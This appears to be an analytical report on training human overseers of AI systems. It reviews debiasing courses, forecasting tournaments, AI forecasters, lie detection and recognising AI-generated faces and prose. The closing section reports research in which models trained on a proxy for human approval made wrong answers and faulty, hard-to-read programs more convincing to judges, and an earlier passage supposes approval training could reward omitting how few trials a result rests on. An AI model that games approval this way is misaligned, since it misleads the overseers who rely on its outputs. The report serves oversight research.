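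Nisbett's group concluded that the rules people can learn and reuse are ones they have already partly worked out from daily life. Everyone has some experience of judging from too few cases, or of being allowed to do something only if they meet a condition, but few people have any use for the logician's "if". This is compatible with Thorndike's theory of shared elements, since people can take the same step of asking how many cases a judgment is based on when they think about slot machines, restaurants or medical trials. Learning such a step also takes far less time than enlarging a cognitive capacity, if that is possible at all.

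### Knowing a rule and failing to use it

People who know a rule often don't see that it applies. Across all the groups in Fong and colleagues' first experiment, 75% of answers used a statistical idea when the problem plainly involved chance, 48% when it involved measurable facts, and 33% when it involved personal impressions. Once people thought to use statistics, they used them about equally well on all three kinds of problem, so most of the difficulty was in noticing that statistics applied.

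Another of their experiments shows how much a cue can matter. Participants were asked why a businesswoman who goes back to restaurants where her first meal was excellent is usually disappointed. Of students who had never taken statistics, 5% suggested that she might simply have been lucky the first time, compared with 80% of research scientists, most with doctorates. When the researchers changed the story to a man in Japan who cannot read the menu and chooses by dropping a pencil on it, 50% of the untrained students suggested luck. The more obvious role of chance brought them much closer to the scientists in noticing it, but did not improve the quality of their answers. Only 10% of the untrained students' statistical answers were good, compared with nearly 80% of the scientists'.

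People tend to think statistically when they can see what the sample is, when something signals chance, and when their culture treats the events as matters of chance. A fluent answer from an AI system offers none of these cues, so an overseer who is impressed by it may not think of it as a sample of one.

As time passes after a lesson, people find it harder to notice where its method applies. In a later experiment, published in 1991, Fong and Nisbett tested some people two weeks after the lesson. These people kept their gain in the domain they had studied and lost part of it in the other, though they still did better there than untrained people.

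*Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) describes a one-semester course that seems designed for this problem. For each reasoning rule, the teacher starts with a case that almost nobody gets wrong. In one such case, someone eats a chocolate bar, has acne the next day and blames the chocolate. The students object, and the teacher invites them to commit to the principle behind their objection, that a correlation alone does not establish a cause. For the rest of the semester, they work on harder cases, such as whether capital punishment or an exercise programme works, with cases for different rules mixed together. When a student forgets a rule, the teacher points back to the easy case. The course also uses rhymes, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses."

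The study had 397 students, some in this course and some in other philosophy courses. Students in this course became better at avoiding four errors: inferring causes from correlations, ignoring regression to the mean, letting past spending sway a decision, and overlooking better alternatives. The effects exceeded d = 0.8 and were still present 16 months later on questions the students had not seen. Training did not reduce a fifth error, the gambler's fallacy, which is the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely.

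This is the best evidence so far that the effects of a reasoning course can last. Unlike most debiasing studies, it also checked whether the trained students had merely become more sceptical, which would have shifted their response criterion without improving their sensitivity. But the students chose their courses, and the tests covered only the rules taught in the course. Bishop had also spent several years developing the class (Florida State University, 2026), so it isn't clear how well another teacher would do with it.

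### Does schooling raise intelligence?

If a single course can have such effects, years of schooling might have larger ones. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates from three kinds of study. The first compared people who had scored alike on an earlier intelligence test but had different amounts of schooling. The second used changes in the law that kept pupils in school longer. The third compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. In the last two, the law or a child's birth date determines who gets extra schooling, so the results are less likely to reflect brighter children staying in school longer.

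An additional year of school raised IQ by 1 to 5 points, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *One Year of School Comes With an IQ Bump, Meta-Analysis Shows*. The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, so the effect is 0.07 to 0.33 standard deviations per year. This looks more impressive than anything in the research on brain training, but it takes a year of full-time teaching.

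Researchers disagree about what schooling improves. An IQ score sums up many separate tests, and school could raise it by teaching vocabulary and arithmetic without making anyone better at thinking in general. Medical Xpress (2018) lists as an open question whether pupils just get better at taking tests or change in some deeper way. Ritchie had studied this with Timothy Bates and Ian Deary in 2015, using about 1,100 Scots who took intelligence tests at age 11 and again at about 70. Those with more education did better on particular tests than their childhood scores predicted, but the data gave no sign that general ability was responsible. Schooling seems to have given them a collection of lasting skills. For a programme that recruits adults who have already been to university, the more useful part of the finding may be that these skills lasted half a century.

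### Games and videos against bias

Debiasing training targets particular errors of judgement and usually takes an hour or two. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared computer games with instructional videos. The training targeted biases including confirmation bias (looking for evidence that supports what one already believes) and anchoring (relying too heavily on the first number that comes to mind). The games warned players about a bias, taught them how it skews judgement, led them to commit it, and then gave them individual feedback and more practice.

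*Debiasing Decisions* reports that the games cut biased answers by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months later, while the videos cut them by at least 19% at both points. Players also improved on kinds of problems that the games had not covered. But the tests still asked about bias, and the people taking them knew they were in a study of it.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, removed that cue. They had 290 business students play a game about confirmation bias either before or after doing an unannounced case in one of their courses. In the case, based on the space shuttle *Challenger* launch, students decided whether a racing team should compete when its engine might fail. Those who had already played the game were 29% less likely to choose to race, the inferior option. Scheduling rather than random assignment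 determined which students played before the case.

PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* concludes that trained people had not overcorrected, because they chose the better answer more often. A single case can't show this. The right answer in this case was not to race, so students whom the game had made more cautious in general would also have done better. The students' written reasons do suggest that they had tested the tempting option less one-sidedly, which is evidence that the training helped. A second case in which the team should race would have settled whether they had overcorrected.

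Professionals can improve as well. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave 40 minutes of training to 71 analysts who assess threats such as floods and terrorism for one European government, and to 118 master's students. Both groups showed less confirmation bias afterwards, both on questions about national risk and on other questions. The study had no untrained group, so some or all of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice. Participants also judged how biased they were compared with others, but their judgments were unrelated to their measured bias, so an oversight team could not find out who needs training by asking.

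Taken together, the randomised trials are less encouraging than the best-known studies. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 trials with 10,941 participants. The average effect was g = 0.26, which puts the average trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained ones. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of methodological bias. Hardly any researchers have tested whether debiasing carries over to a different setting after a delay. In a post about the results, *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, the team adds that games worked better than lectures, and that making a decision and immediately learning where it had gone wrong seemed to matter most.

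### Drawing the argument

A trained overseer would have to judge arguments, and general lessons about bias may not help with that. In *Rational Thinking and Argument Evaluation in Higher Education Students* (2026), 149 students took either a short computer course on biases and rational decisions or a course on reading strategy. A week later, the rationality course had raised scores on a test of rational thinking by about 0.46 standard deviations, but its effect on judging whether reasons support a claim was 0.00. Both groups improved equally at judging this, perhaps from taking the test. Before any training, the better rational thinkers had also been the better judges of arguments, which could easily lead a course designer to expect that training one skill will improve the other.

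Argument mapping teaches students to analyse arguments by drawing them as diagrams. A student puts the conclusion of a passage at the top and the reasons beneath it, with lines linking each reason to the claim it supports. Reasons that support a claim only in combination share a line, and objections go in a different colour. This forces the student to ask what each sentence is for, and often exposes a premise that the writer left out. In *Using argument mapping to improve critical thinking skills*, Van Gelder (2015) argues that mapping helps because arguments are complex and pictures generally help people handle complexity. He also points out that few teachers are skilled enough to teach it.

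*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) evaluated a 12-week university seminar in which students mapped extracts from philosophy papers and received individual feedback every week. They improved more than other students (d = 0.71) on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. These questions use short passages on many subjects, so the skill carried over to material outside philosophy. But students were not randomly assigned to the seminar, and those who sign up for 12 weeks of argument mapping are probably more motivated than most. The seminar also gave them a lot of practice and personal attention, so the comparison does not show how much the diagrams themselves contributed. *An Accessible and User-Friendly Argument Mapping App* (Surovell, 2023) introduces a mapping app and claims that mapping is about twice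 as effective as other ways of teaching critical thinking, but the same doubt applies to that claim.

### A method that intelligence analysts learn

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique taught by intelligence agencies, looks as though it should work at least as well. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised it to stop analysts from settling too early on one explanation. The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis across the top of a table and every item of evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it.

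In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested the analysis of competing hypotheses on working analysts. Some had just learned the technique and used it to judge the probabilities of several hypotheses, while others from the same intake had no such training and worked however they liked. The untrained analysts were slightly more accurate. The researchers afterwards adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and averaged them across analysts, which reduced the error by 61%. Heerma van Voss and colleagues are more favourable to structured techniques in general and list them among the ways to reduce bias, though they acknowledge a controversy over whether the techniques work.

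One likely reason for the failure is that a tally of inconsistencies leaves out how strong each item is. Say one piece of evidence is 20 times more likely if hypothesis A is true than if B is, and three other independent pieces are each 1.5 times more likely if B is true. Together the three favour B by a factor of about 3.4 (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), so the evidence as a whole still favours A by a factor of nearly six. But an analyst who counts inconsistencies will pick B, because three items count against A and only one counts against B. Heuer did tell analysts to consider how much each item discriminates between hypotheses, but the table gives them no way to calculate it.

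### Training people or building tools

The case for rationality training is that some of it works and most people have had none. The essay *Is Rationality Teachable?* acknowledges that many attempts have failed, but cites experiments in which a warning alone reduced hindsight bias and the influence of how a choice is worded. Warnings did little against anchoring. The educational psychologist John Sweller is much less hopeful. EducationHQ's *National curriculum's omission of cognitive biases a surprising oversight* reports his view that people think critically about a subject because they know a lot about it, and that no teaching strategy can supply the ability separately. Michael Noetel, who worked on the 2025 meta-analysis, replies that students can learn to make sound decisions if they learn how decisions go wrong. The telephone survey is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of Sweller's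 position, because the course taught statistics and the callers asked about baseball. His position is more plausible for argument evaluation.

The alternative to training overseers is to change how the problem is presented. *Is Rationality Teachable?* mentions that people reason better about probabilities when they see them as counts. If 1% of an AI system's outputs are bad, and an automatic checker flags 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones, it is hard to see from the percentages how likely a flagged output is to be bad. In a batch of 1,000 outputs, though, 10 are bad, and the checker flags 9 of them along with 99 of the 990 good ones. Only 9 of the 108 flagged outputs, or about 8%, are bad. A display can do this conversion every time, even for overseers who have never heard of base rates.

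Tools look most useful where training is least effective. If the main difficulty is noticing that a rule applies, a form with the question "How many cases is this based on?" could remind people with almost no effort. It would not teach them what to do with the answer, as the untrained students' poor explanations show, and it can only include questions its designer thought of. People may also stop reading a question that appears on every screen, much as Claude Code's users tired of approving commands. It therefore seems sensible to use prompts for errors that designers can list in advance, and to spend training time on using the rules well and recognising cases the forms don't cover.

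The form would also remind overseers to consider chance, by requiring the number of trials to be stated. In the restaurant problem, 50% of untrained students thought of chance when the story contained a reminder of it, but 5% did when it contained none. Training an AI on human approval could remove such reminders by favouring answers that report an impressive result and leave out how few trials it rests on.

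## Learning to judge probabilities from scored predictions

Researchers mostly tested these reasoning courses with written problems and decided themselves which answers were good. Forecasting is a stricter test because predictions can be checked against what happens. It also resembles much of an overseer's work, since an overseer who says a program is probably safe to run is making a forecast. Irving and Askell modelled their superjudges on people who had become unusually good at forecasting.

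### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

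Exaggerating one's confidence worsens the expected score under this rule. Someone who believes an event has an 80% chance can expect to score 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 by forecasting 80%, and 0.20 by forecasting 100%.

The average score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgements that prove right. If events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time, the calibration error is zero. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Variability depends only on how common the events are, which the forecaster can't control.

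Suppose three people forecast the same 100 events, half of which happen. The first gives every event a 50% chance. The other two rate the same 50 events as likely. Of those, 40 happen, as do 10 of the other 50. Variability is 0.25 for all three people.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every event | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% for the likely events, 20% for the rest | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
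| 100% for the likely events, 0% for the rest | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts are uninformative. The third knows as much as the second but is overconfident. A warning about overconfidence might quickly help the third forecaster, but it wouldn't help the first, who needs to find information or make better use of it. Resolution is roughly the equivalent of sensitivity (d′) for a judge who states probabilities instead of simply objecting or not.

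### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a forecasting tournament between five university-based groups. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments that the winning group, the Good Judgment Project, ran during the first two years. The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. Volunteers had to have a bachelor's degree and take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Most were men, and nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate training.

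The first year began with 2,246 people. Over the two years, the project scored forecasts on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Participants could revise a forecast until the question closed. They received $150 for the first year, regardless of accuracy. They could see their own scores and those of the best forecasters on leader boards.

The project randomly assigned people to different kinds of training and ways of working, such as alone or in a team. The training took about 45 minutes at first and less than an hour in later versions. One kind, probability training, taught people to start from a reference class, a set of similar past events, and check how often the outcome had occurred. It also taught them to average estimates from polls, models and expert panels, to project trends forward, and to watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias.

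One forecasting question was whether a clash in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone in the last four months of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the rate of such clashes in past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. Then, in December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question and untrained individuals 1.31. The tournament added up the errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, so its scale runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. The teams had followed a sensible procedure and still did worse than people with no training, so the score on a single question is weak evidence of skill.

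The control group also made forecasts and saw its scores, so the experiment measured what a lesson adds to scored practice. It did not measure the effect of scoring alone.

### How much the lesson helped

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed the training through four yearly tournaments. Probability training improved Brier scores by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in successive years. These figures imply effect sizes of about 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, so the average trained forecaster did better than roughly 61% to 73% of untrained ones. Mellers and colleagues found that both calibration and resolution improved, so the training did more than make people cautious.

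The trained forecasters were ahead at the beginning and the end of each tournament, so the benefit of a lesson lasted about nine months. There is less evidence that one lesson works for years, because the researchers kept revising the lesson. Surprisingly, Chang and colleagues found no significant advantage in later tournaments for people who had already forecast for a season. Perhaps people learn little about how they made a judgement from scores that arrive months later.

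In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked a box to show which principles they had used. Forecasts were more accurate when they used reference classes, meaning comparisons with similar past events, but not when they drew on the module's political science lessons. Forecasters chose which principles to use on each question, so this doesn't prove that reference classes caused the gain, but they are the obvious place to start when designing a course for overseers.

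### Teams, top performers and algorithms

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the project's victory to training along with teams, prediction markets, grouping the best forecasters together, and algorithms that combined everyone's forecasts. The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, on the 0-to-2 scale, for forecasts made at different points while a question was open.

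| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite teams of superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, the lesson improved the score of people working alone by 0.03. Trained people in teams did better by a further 0.08, and superforecasters by another 0.09, so the lesson accounts for about 15% of the gap in score between an untrained individual and a superforecaster. This share is approximate because the methods overlap. In the last week, the lesson made no difference to people in teams, perhaps because their teammates were already correcting the errors it covered.

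The superforecasters were the top 2% from the first year, 60 people whom the project placed in five elite teams. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) reports that for two years in a row their scores did not slip towards the average, as they should have if luck had put them at the top. Skill must have played a large part. But because they all worked in elite teams, nobody knows how they would have done alone. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Their lead therefore combines the effects of selection, elite teammates and effort.

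The algorithms gave more weight to better forecasters and to recent forecasts, then "extremised" the result, which means moving it closer to 0% or 100% (Collins, *Better forecasting*). Extremising makes sense when people know different things. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies a forecast of 70%. The average of their forecasts is 70%, but a person who had both pieces would forecast about 84%. The figures in the table are for individual forecasts, so they leave out whatever this step added.

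Of these methods, only the lesson is a trained technique. A team is a way of organising people, an algorithm is a tool, and promoting the top 2% is selection. People in teams learned to criticise one another's reasoning constructively, but they could use that skill only with teammates.

### Effort, volunteers and time

Trained people may have done better simply because they tried harder, since they knew they had taken a lesson and the control group had no substitute activity. But the trained group didn't make more forecasts or report spending more time (3.7 hours a week, versus 4.1 for the control group). Mellers and colleagues also found that the gain remained after they adjusted for how early and how often people forecast.

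In the first year, another group received scenario training, which taught people to imagine more possible futures and question their assumptions. The group's scores improved by 11%, about as much as with probability training, though the larger sample that Mellers and colleagues analysed slightly favoured probability training. Both lessons covered common biases, which may explain the similar results. But any serious-looking lesson might have helped a little, and the experiment did not include an irrelevant lesson to test this.

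The volunteers were unusual. Random assignment makes the comparison between them fair, but it doesn't establish that the lesson would work on other people. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) lists cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness among the predictors of accuracy. After the first year, however, Chang and colleagues found no sign that more able forecasters gained either more or less from training. An AI company would probably recruit graduates too, but people who judge outputs all day for a wage may not be as keen as people who spend hours a week forecasting for a small reward.

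The questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and none for much more than a year. In 2022 a research group asked superforecasters and subject experts about longer-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and finds the two groups about equally accurate over periods of up to three years. It does not compare trained people with untrained people, so it is still unknown how far ahead the lesson helps.

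### Which oversight tasks can be scored

Forecasters need to answer many questions before their scores reliably show who is better. If a certain kind of event happens 80% of the time, someone who always forecasts 80% will beat someone who always forecasts 70% by an average of only 0.01 per question on the 0-to-1 scale. On any single question, the first is ahead by 0.05 if the event happens, and the second is ahead by 0.15 if it doesn't. The average gap would not reach twice its standard error until they had answered about 250 independent questions.

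People learning to judge probabilities also need to find out clearly, and preferably soon, whether their predictions were right. Mellers and colleagues note that earlier research found good calibration among meteorologists predicting rain, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, who all got repeated, unambiguous feedback.

Code with tests meets these conditions well. An overseer can state the probability that a program will pass a set of hidden tests, run them, and get a score within minutes. An instructor can also insert known faults into some of an AI system's reports and ask trainees how likely each report is to contain one. Both outcomes are only proxies for what matters, since a program can pass its tests and still be faulty, and a planted fault may not resemble the ones a model produces.

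Calibration learned this way can also fail at work if faults are rarer there than in practice. Suppose half the practice reports contain a fault, and trainees learn that a certain warning sign makes a fault 80% likely, which raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1. If only 2% of real reports are faulty, the same sign raises the odds from 1:49 to 4:49, a probability of about 8%. Trainees who still say 80% will be overconfident. They need the project's lesson as well as the practice, because it teaches them to start from how often such faults occur, which would prevent this mistake.

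Other tasks supply no usable score. If an overseer estimates that a system's advice will harm a company over the next decade, the answer will come too late to improve the overseer's judgement, and other causes will have affected it. An overseer who judges whether a new line of research is sound may have no reference class to start from, and the field may take years to agree on the answer. (A proof that a computer can check is an exception.)

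Overseers also get no feedback on a prediction when they step in to prevent the outcome. Someone who stops an agent because its next action seems 70% likely to delete customer records never learns whether it would have done so. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes the same problem with forecasts of what would happen under a policy that nobody adopts. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying this problem with a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. Overseers of software agents could sometimes do something similar by letting the blocked action run in an isolated copy of the system, but they can't do this when the action affects a patient or an election.

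### AI forecasters catch up

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as superforecasters on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports results from ForecastBench, a continuously updated test on events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. Several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms.

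Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. It objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the forecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated them. It also argues that the AI systems may owe much of their accuracy to market prices, since an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no human or machine entry clearly beat the market prices after adjusting for the number of entries, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

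Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a contest that avoids some of these problems. Each season, ten of its best human forecasters compete against an AI team on new questions, and the humans can see and discuss one another's forecasts (*FutureEval Spring Results*). The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio: the probability the human team gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the AI team gave it. In the second quarter of 2025, the humans led by 20 points per question, which means they typically gave the outcome about 22% more probability than the AI team did (61% instead of 50%, say). By summer 2026 the lead was 0.26 points, or about 0.3% more probability (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten humans still outscored every individual bot.

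Choosing team members by their past records matters for bots too. The AI team consisted of the ten bots with the best records on other questions, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the humans by 12 points.

For routine probability estimates, an overseer's own forecast is a weak check on a leading AI system, because the lesson moves people only a small part of the way towards superforecasters, whom the best systems already match. If a trained overseer and such a system disagree about an ordinary question, the overseer is probably further off. It makes more sense to score the system's past forecasts against events, which requires outcomes but no human forecaster. This is also cheaper than hiring a team of superforecasters, which by Alexander's account costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks for one problem.

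People can contribute more on conditional questions, such as how likely a leak would be if an agent had access to a customer database. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought the systems still trailed the top superforecasters. This advantage may not last, and it belongs to the best forecasters, not to everyone who has had an hour of training.

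Overseers can also examine what an estimate is based on. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system's forecasts of interest-rate decisions matched the market's. According to the system's explanation of one forecast, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Someone who reads that explanation knows not to treat the forecast and the market price as independent estimates.

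Human and AI forecasters can also agree and both be wrong if they rely on the same past. Alexander reports that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one within months. Well-calibrated forecasters will sometimes be surprised like this, but they would not keep erring in the same direction. Past rates of progress are a poor reference class when progress is speeding up. An overseer who checked an AI system's 5% estimate against a panel of superforecasters would have found no disagreement to warn them of the error.

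## Learning to spot errors and deception in AI output

Unlike a forecaster, who eventually finds out what happened, an overseer often has only the AI system's answer from which to judge whether something is wrong. Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well overseers can tell bad outputs from good ones. A course can raise it only if the two differ in some way that people can learn to see. Psychologists have studied this problem longest in research on detecting human liars.

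### Lessons in catching liars

People with no training judge about 54% of true and false statements correctly, when guessing would get 50%. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) pooled 30 experiments that compared trained people with a control group. The average gain was g = 0.33, which puts the average trained person ahead of about 63% of untrained ones. In the 11 experiments that scored lies and truths separately, the gain was 0.42 on lies and 0.06 on truths. Trained people caught more lies without accusing more honest speakers, so they had not just become more suspicious. But people taught the signs of honesty improved only at recognising truths.

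The gains are modest because lying leaves few signs. Researchers have examined 158 possible signs, such as gestures and hesitations. Most had no connection with lying, and most of the rest were only weakly connected. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) considers whether people perform poorly because they look for the wrong signs or because there are too few good ones to find. Training could fix the first problem but not the second, and the research on the 158 signs suggests that the second is the main one.

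In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to a course on micro-expressions (fleeting facial movements that supposedly reveal a hidden emotion), a bogus course, or no course. Those who took the real course were no better at telling which speakers on video were lying.

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* found that lessons about what liars say worked better than lessons about how they look or sound. Only the lessons about what liars say could be applied to text, and they probably would not help an overseer much. They rely on differences between how people describe events they experienced and events they made up. A language model produces true and false sentences by the same process and has no memory of events to draw on in either case.

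### Faces made by a computer

AI-generated images can contain a different kind of sign, a mistake by the generator. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn to spot such mistakes. They recruited ordinary people and super-recognisers, who score far above average on tests of remembering and matching faces. BBC Science Focus' *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not* puts super-recognisers at 1–2% of the population.

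Participants saw one face at a time and had ten seconds to say whether it was real. The set contained 80 photographs and 80 faces from StyleGAN3, the most advanced generator of its kind at the time. In the training, which took about five minutes, people looked at six generated faces with the faults pointed out, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. They then judged ten faces with feedback and saw the examples again. The third column of the table is estimated from each group's average d′ and response criterion.

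| Group | AI faces flagged | Real faces flagged (estimate) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people, untrained | 31% | 46% | −0.49 |
| Ordinary people, trained | 51% | 51% | −0.07 |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 37% | 0.02 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 37% | 0.74 |

Untrained ordinary people did worse than chance because they judged generated faces to be real more often than photographs. One proposed reason is that these generators produce unusually average faces, which look familiar. Training removed this illusion but only brought ordinary people up to chance, even though its effect size for them, about 0.8, is large for this field. The super-recognisers improved more, with an effect size of about 1.2, and ended up better than chance, though they still missed a third of the generated faces.

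Gray and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the trained and untrained groups, which were separate samples. But the trained super-recognisers had scored slightly lower than the untrained ones on some of the face tests, so greater natural ability does not explain their advantage. In a second experiment, participants saw a real and a generated face side by side, so they could not score well just by calling more faces fake. Trained super-recognisers picked the generated face 64% of the time and untrained ones 54%. Ordinary people picked it 48% of the time with training and 42% without. Nobody tested whether the gains lasted.

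The experiment also did not test trained people on a newer generator. But Gray and colleagues point out that untrained super-recognisers beat chance in an earlier study of faces from StyleGAN2, the previous version. They also describe two studies of morphed passport photographs, which blend two people's faces so that both can use the same passport. In one, the morphs had blurred hair and jawlines, and training people to look for the blurring helped. In the other, the researchers removed the blurring and taught people to look for subtler signs, such as overly smooth skin, and the training had no effect.

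### People who recognise AI prose

People have done much better with text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge whether a person or an AI system had written each article they read. Every batch had 30 human-written magazine or newspaper articles and 30 AI-written ones with the same titles. Four freelancers who did not use chatbots for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, a d′ of roughly 0.1. Five who used chatbots heavily for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 3% of the human ones, a d′ of about 3.3. The two groups were almost equally confident.

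None of the five had any training or feedback. They had apparently learned from their ordinary work, though the study can't prove this. Russell and colleagues first found one freelancer who was nearly perfect, then looked for others with a similar background. Perhaps people with a good ear for prose are more likely to take up this kind of editing.

The original test used articles by GPT-4o. The same five people then judged articles by other models, and articles that the researchers had altered to make detection harder. The table shows the share of AI articles they caught.

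| Source of the AI articles | Majority vote of the five | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 87% | 93% |
| o1-Pro | 97% | 90% | 17% |
| o1-Pro, rewritten to sound human | 100% | 87% | 0% |

The majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, counting the human-written ones. But two readers had trouble with an unfamiliar model. Reader 2 had never used Claude and relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses. In the Claude batch, this reader also flagged 30% of the human articles as AI-written, up from none in the first batch. Reader 3 treated informal writing as a sign of a human author, but o1-Pro can write informally.

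Russell and colleagues also turned the experts' explanations into a written guide and gave it to two AI models. On the hardest batch, neither model caught more than 3% of the AI articles, even with the guide. Those models are old, and current ones might do better. Still, the result suggests that the experts knew more than they could put into a list, which would make the skill harder to teach in a short course.

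### Why a lesson on cues expires

A cue is useful only as long as the generator keeps making the mistake it points to. Training automatically removes mistakes from the kind of face generator that Gray and colleagues used. One network makes faces, a second is trained to distinguish them from photographs, and the first learns from the differences the second detects. Retraining can also remove a chatbot's quirks.

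How much a judge loses depends on how many cues they use. If cues are independent and a judge weighs them in the best way, the sensitivities combine as

d′ = √(d₁² + d₂² + …)

Suppose one judge relies on a single obvious cue with a d′ of 2.0. Another uses that cue and three faint ones with a d′ of 0.6 each, for a total d′ of 2.25. If half the outputs are bad and neither judge leans towards objecting, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 87%, a difference that would be hard to detect on a normal test. When a new generator no longer produces the obvious cue, the first judge's accuracy falls to 50% and the second's to 70%.

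This is probably why Reader 3 failed so suddenly while most of the others did not. It probably also explains why the five readers' vote stayed accurate, since they did not all rely on the same cues. Testing trainees only on more output from the generator they practised on would miss this weakness.

Even a perfect detector of AI prose would have limited use in oversight, because overseers already know that an AI system wrote the answer. They need to know whether the answer is correct, and a correct answer can be full of clichés.

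### What subject knowledge adds

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, shows how much harder it is to judge content without knowing the subject. David Rein and colleagues published it in 2023, partly to support research on scalable oversight. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, even though they spent more than half an hour on each question and could search the web.

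The outsiders were intelligent and motivated and had plenty of time, so a lesson in careful reasoning would probably not have closed a gap of 31 points. The experts later recognised some of their own wrong answers as mistakes, and without these they would have scored 74%. Leading AI models have long since passed that score, so experts supervising one would now be in the outsiders' position.

### Can training on approval make errors harder to see?

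Overseers may also face errors that training has made more convincing. Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong answers after a model had trained on a stand-in for human approval. With one of the reward schemes for the reading task, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, above the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

Wen and colleagues checked whether people had stopped trying. The readers used their full three minutes with both models, and the students who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's faulty programs had more tangled logic and were harder to read, so the students relied more on their tests, which the programs passed.

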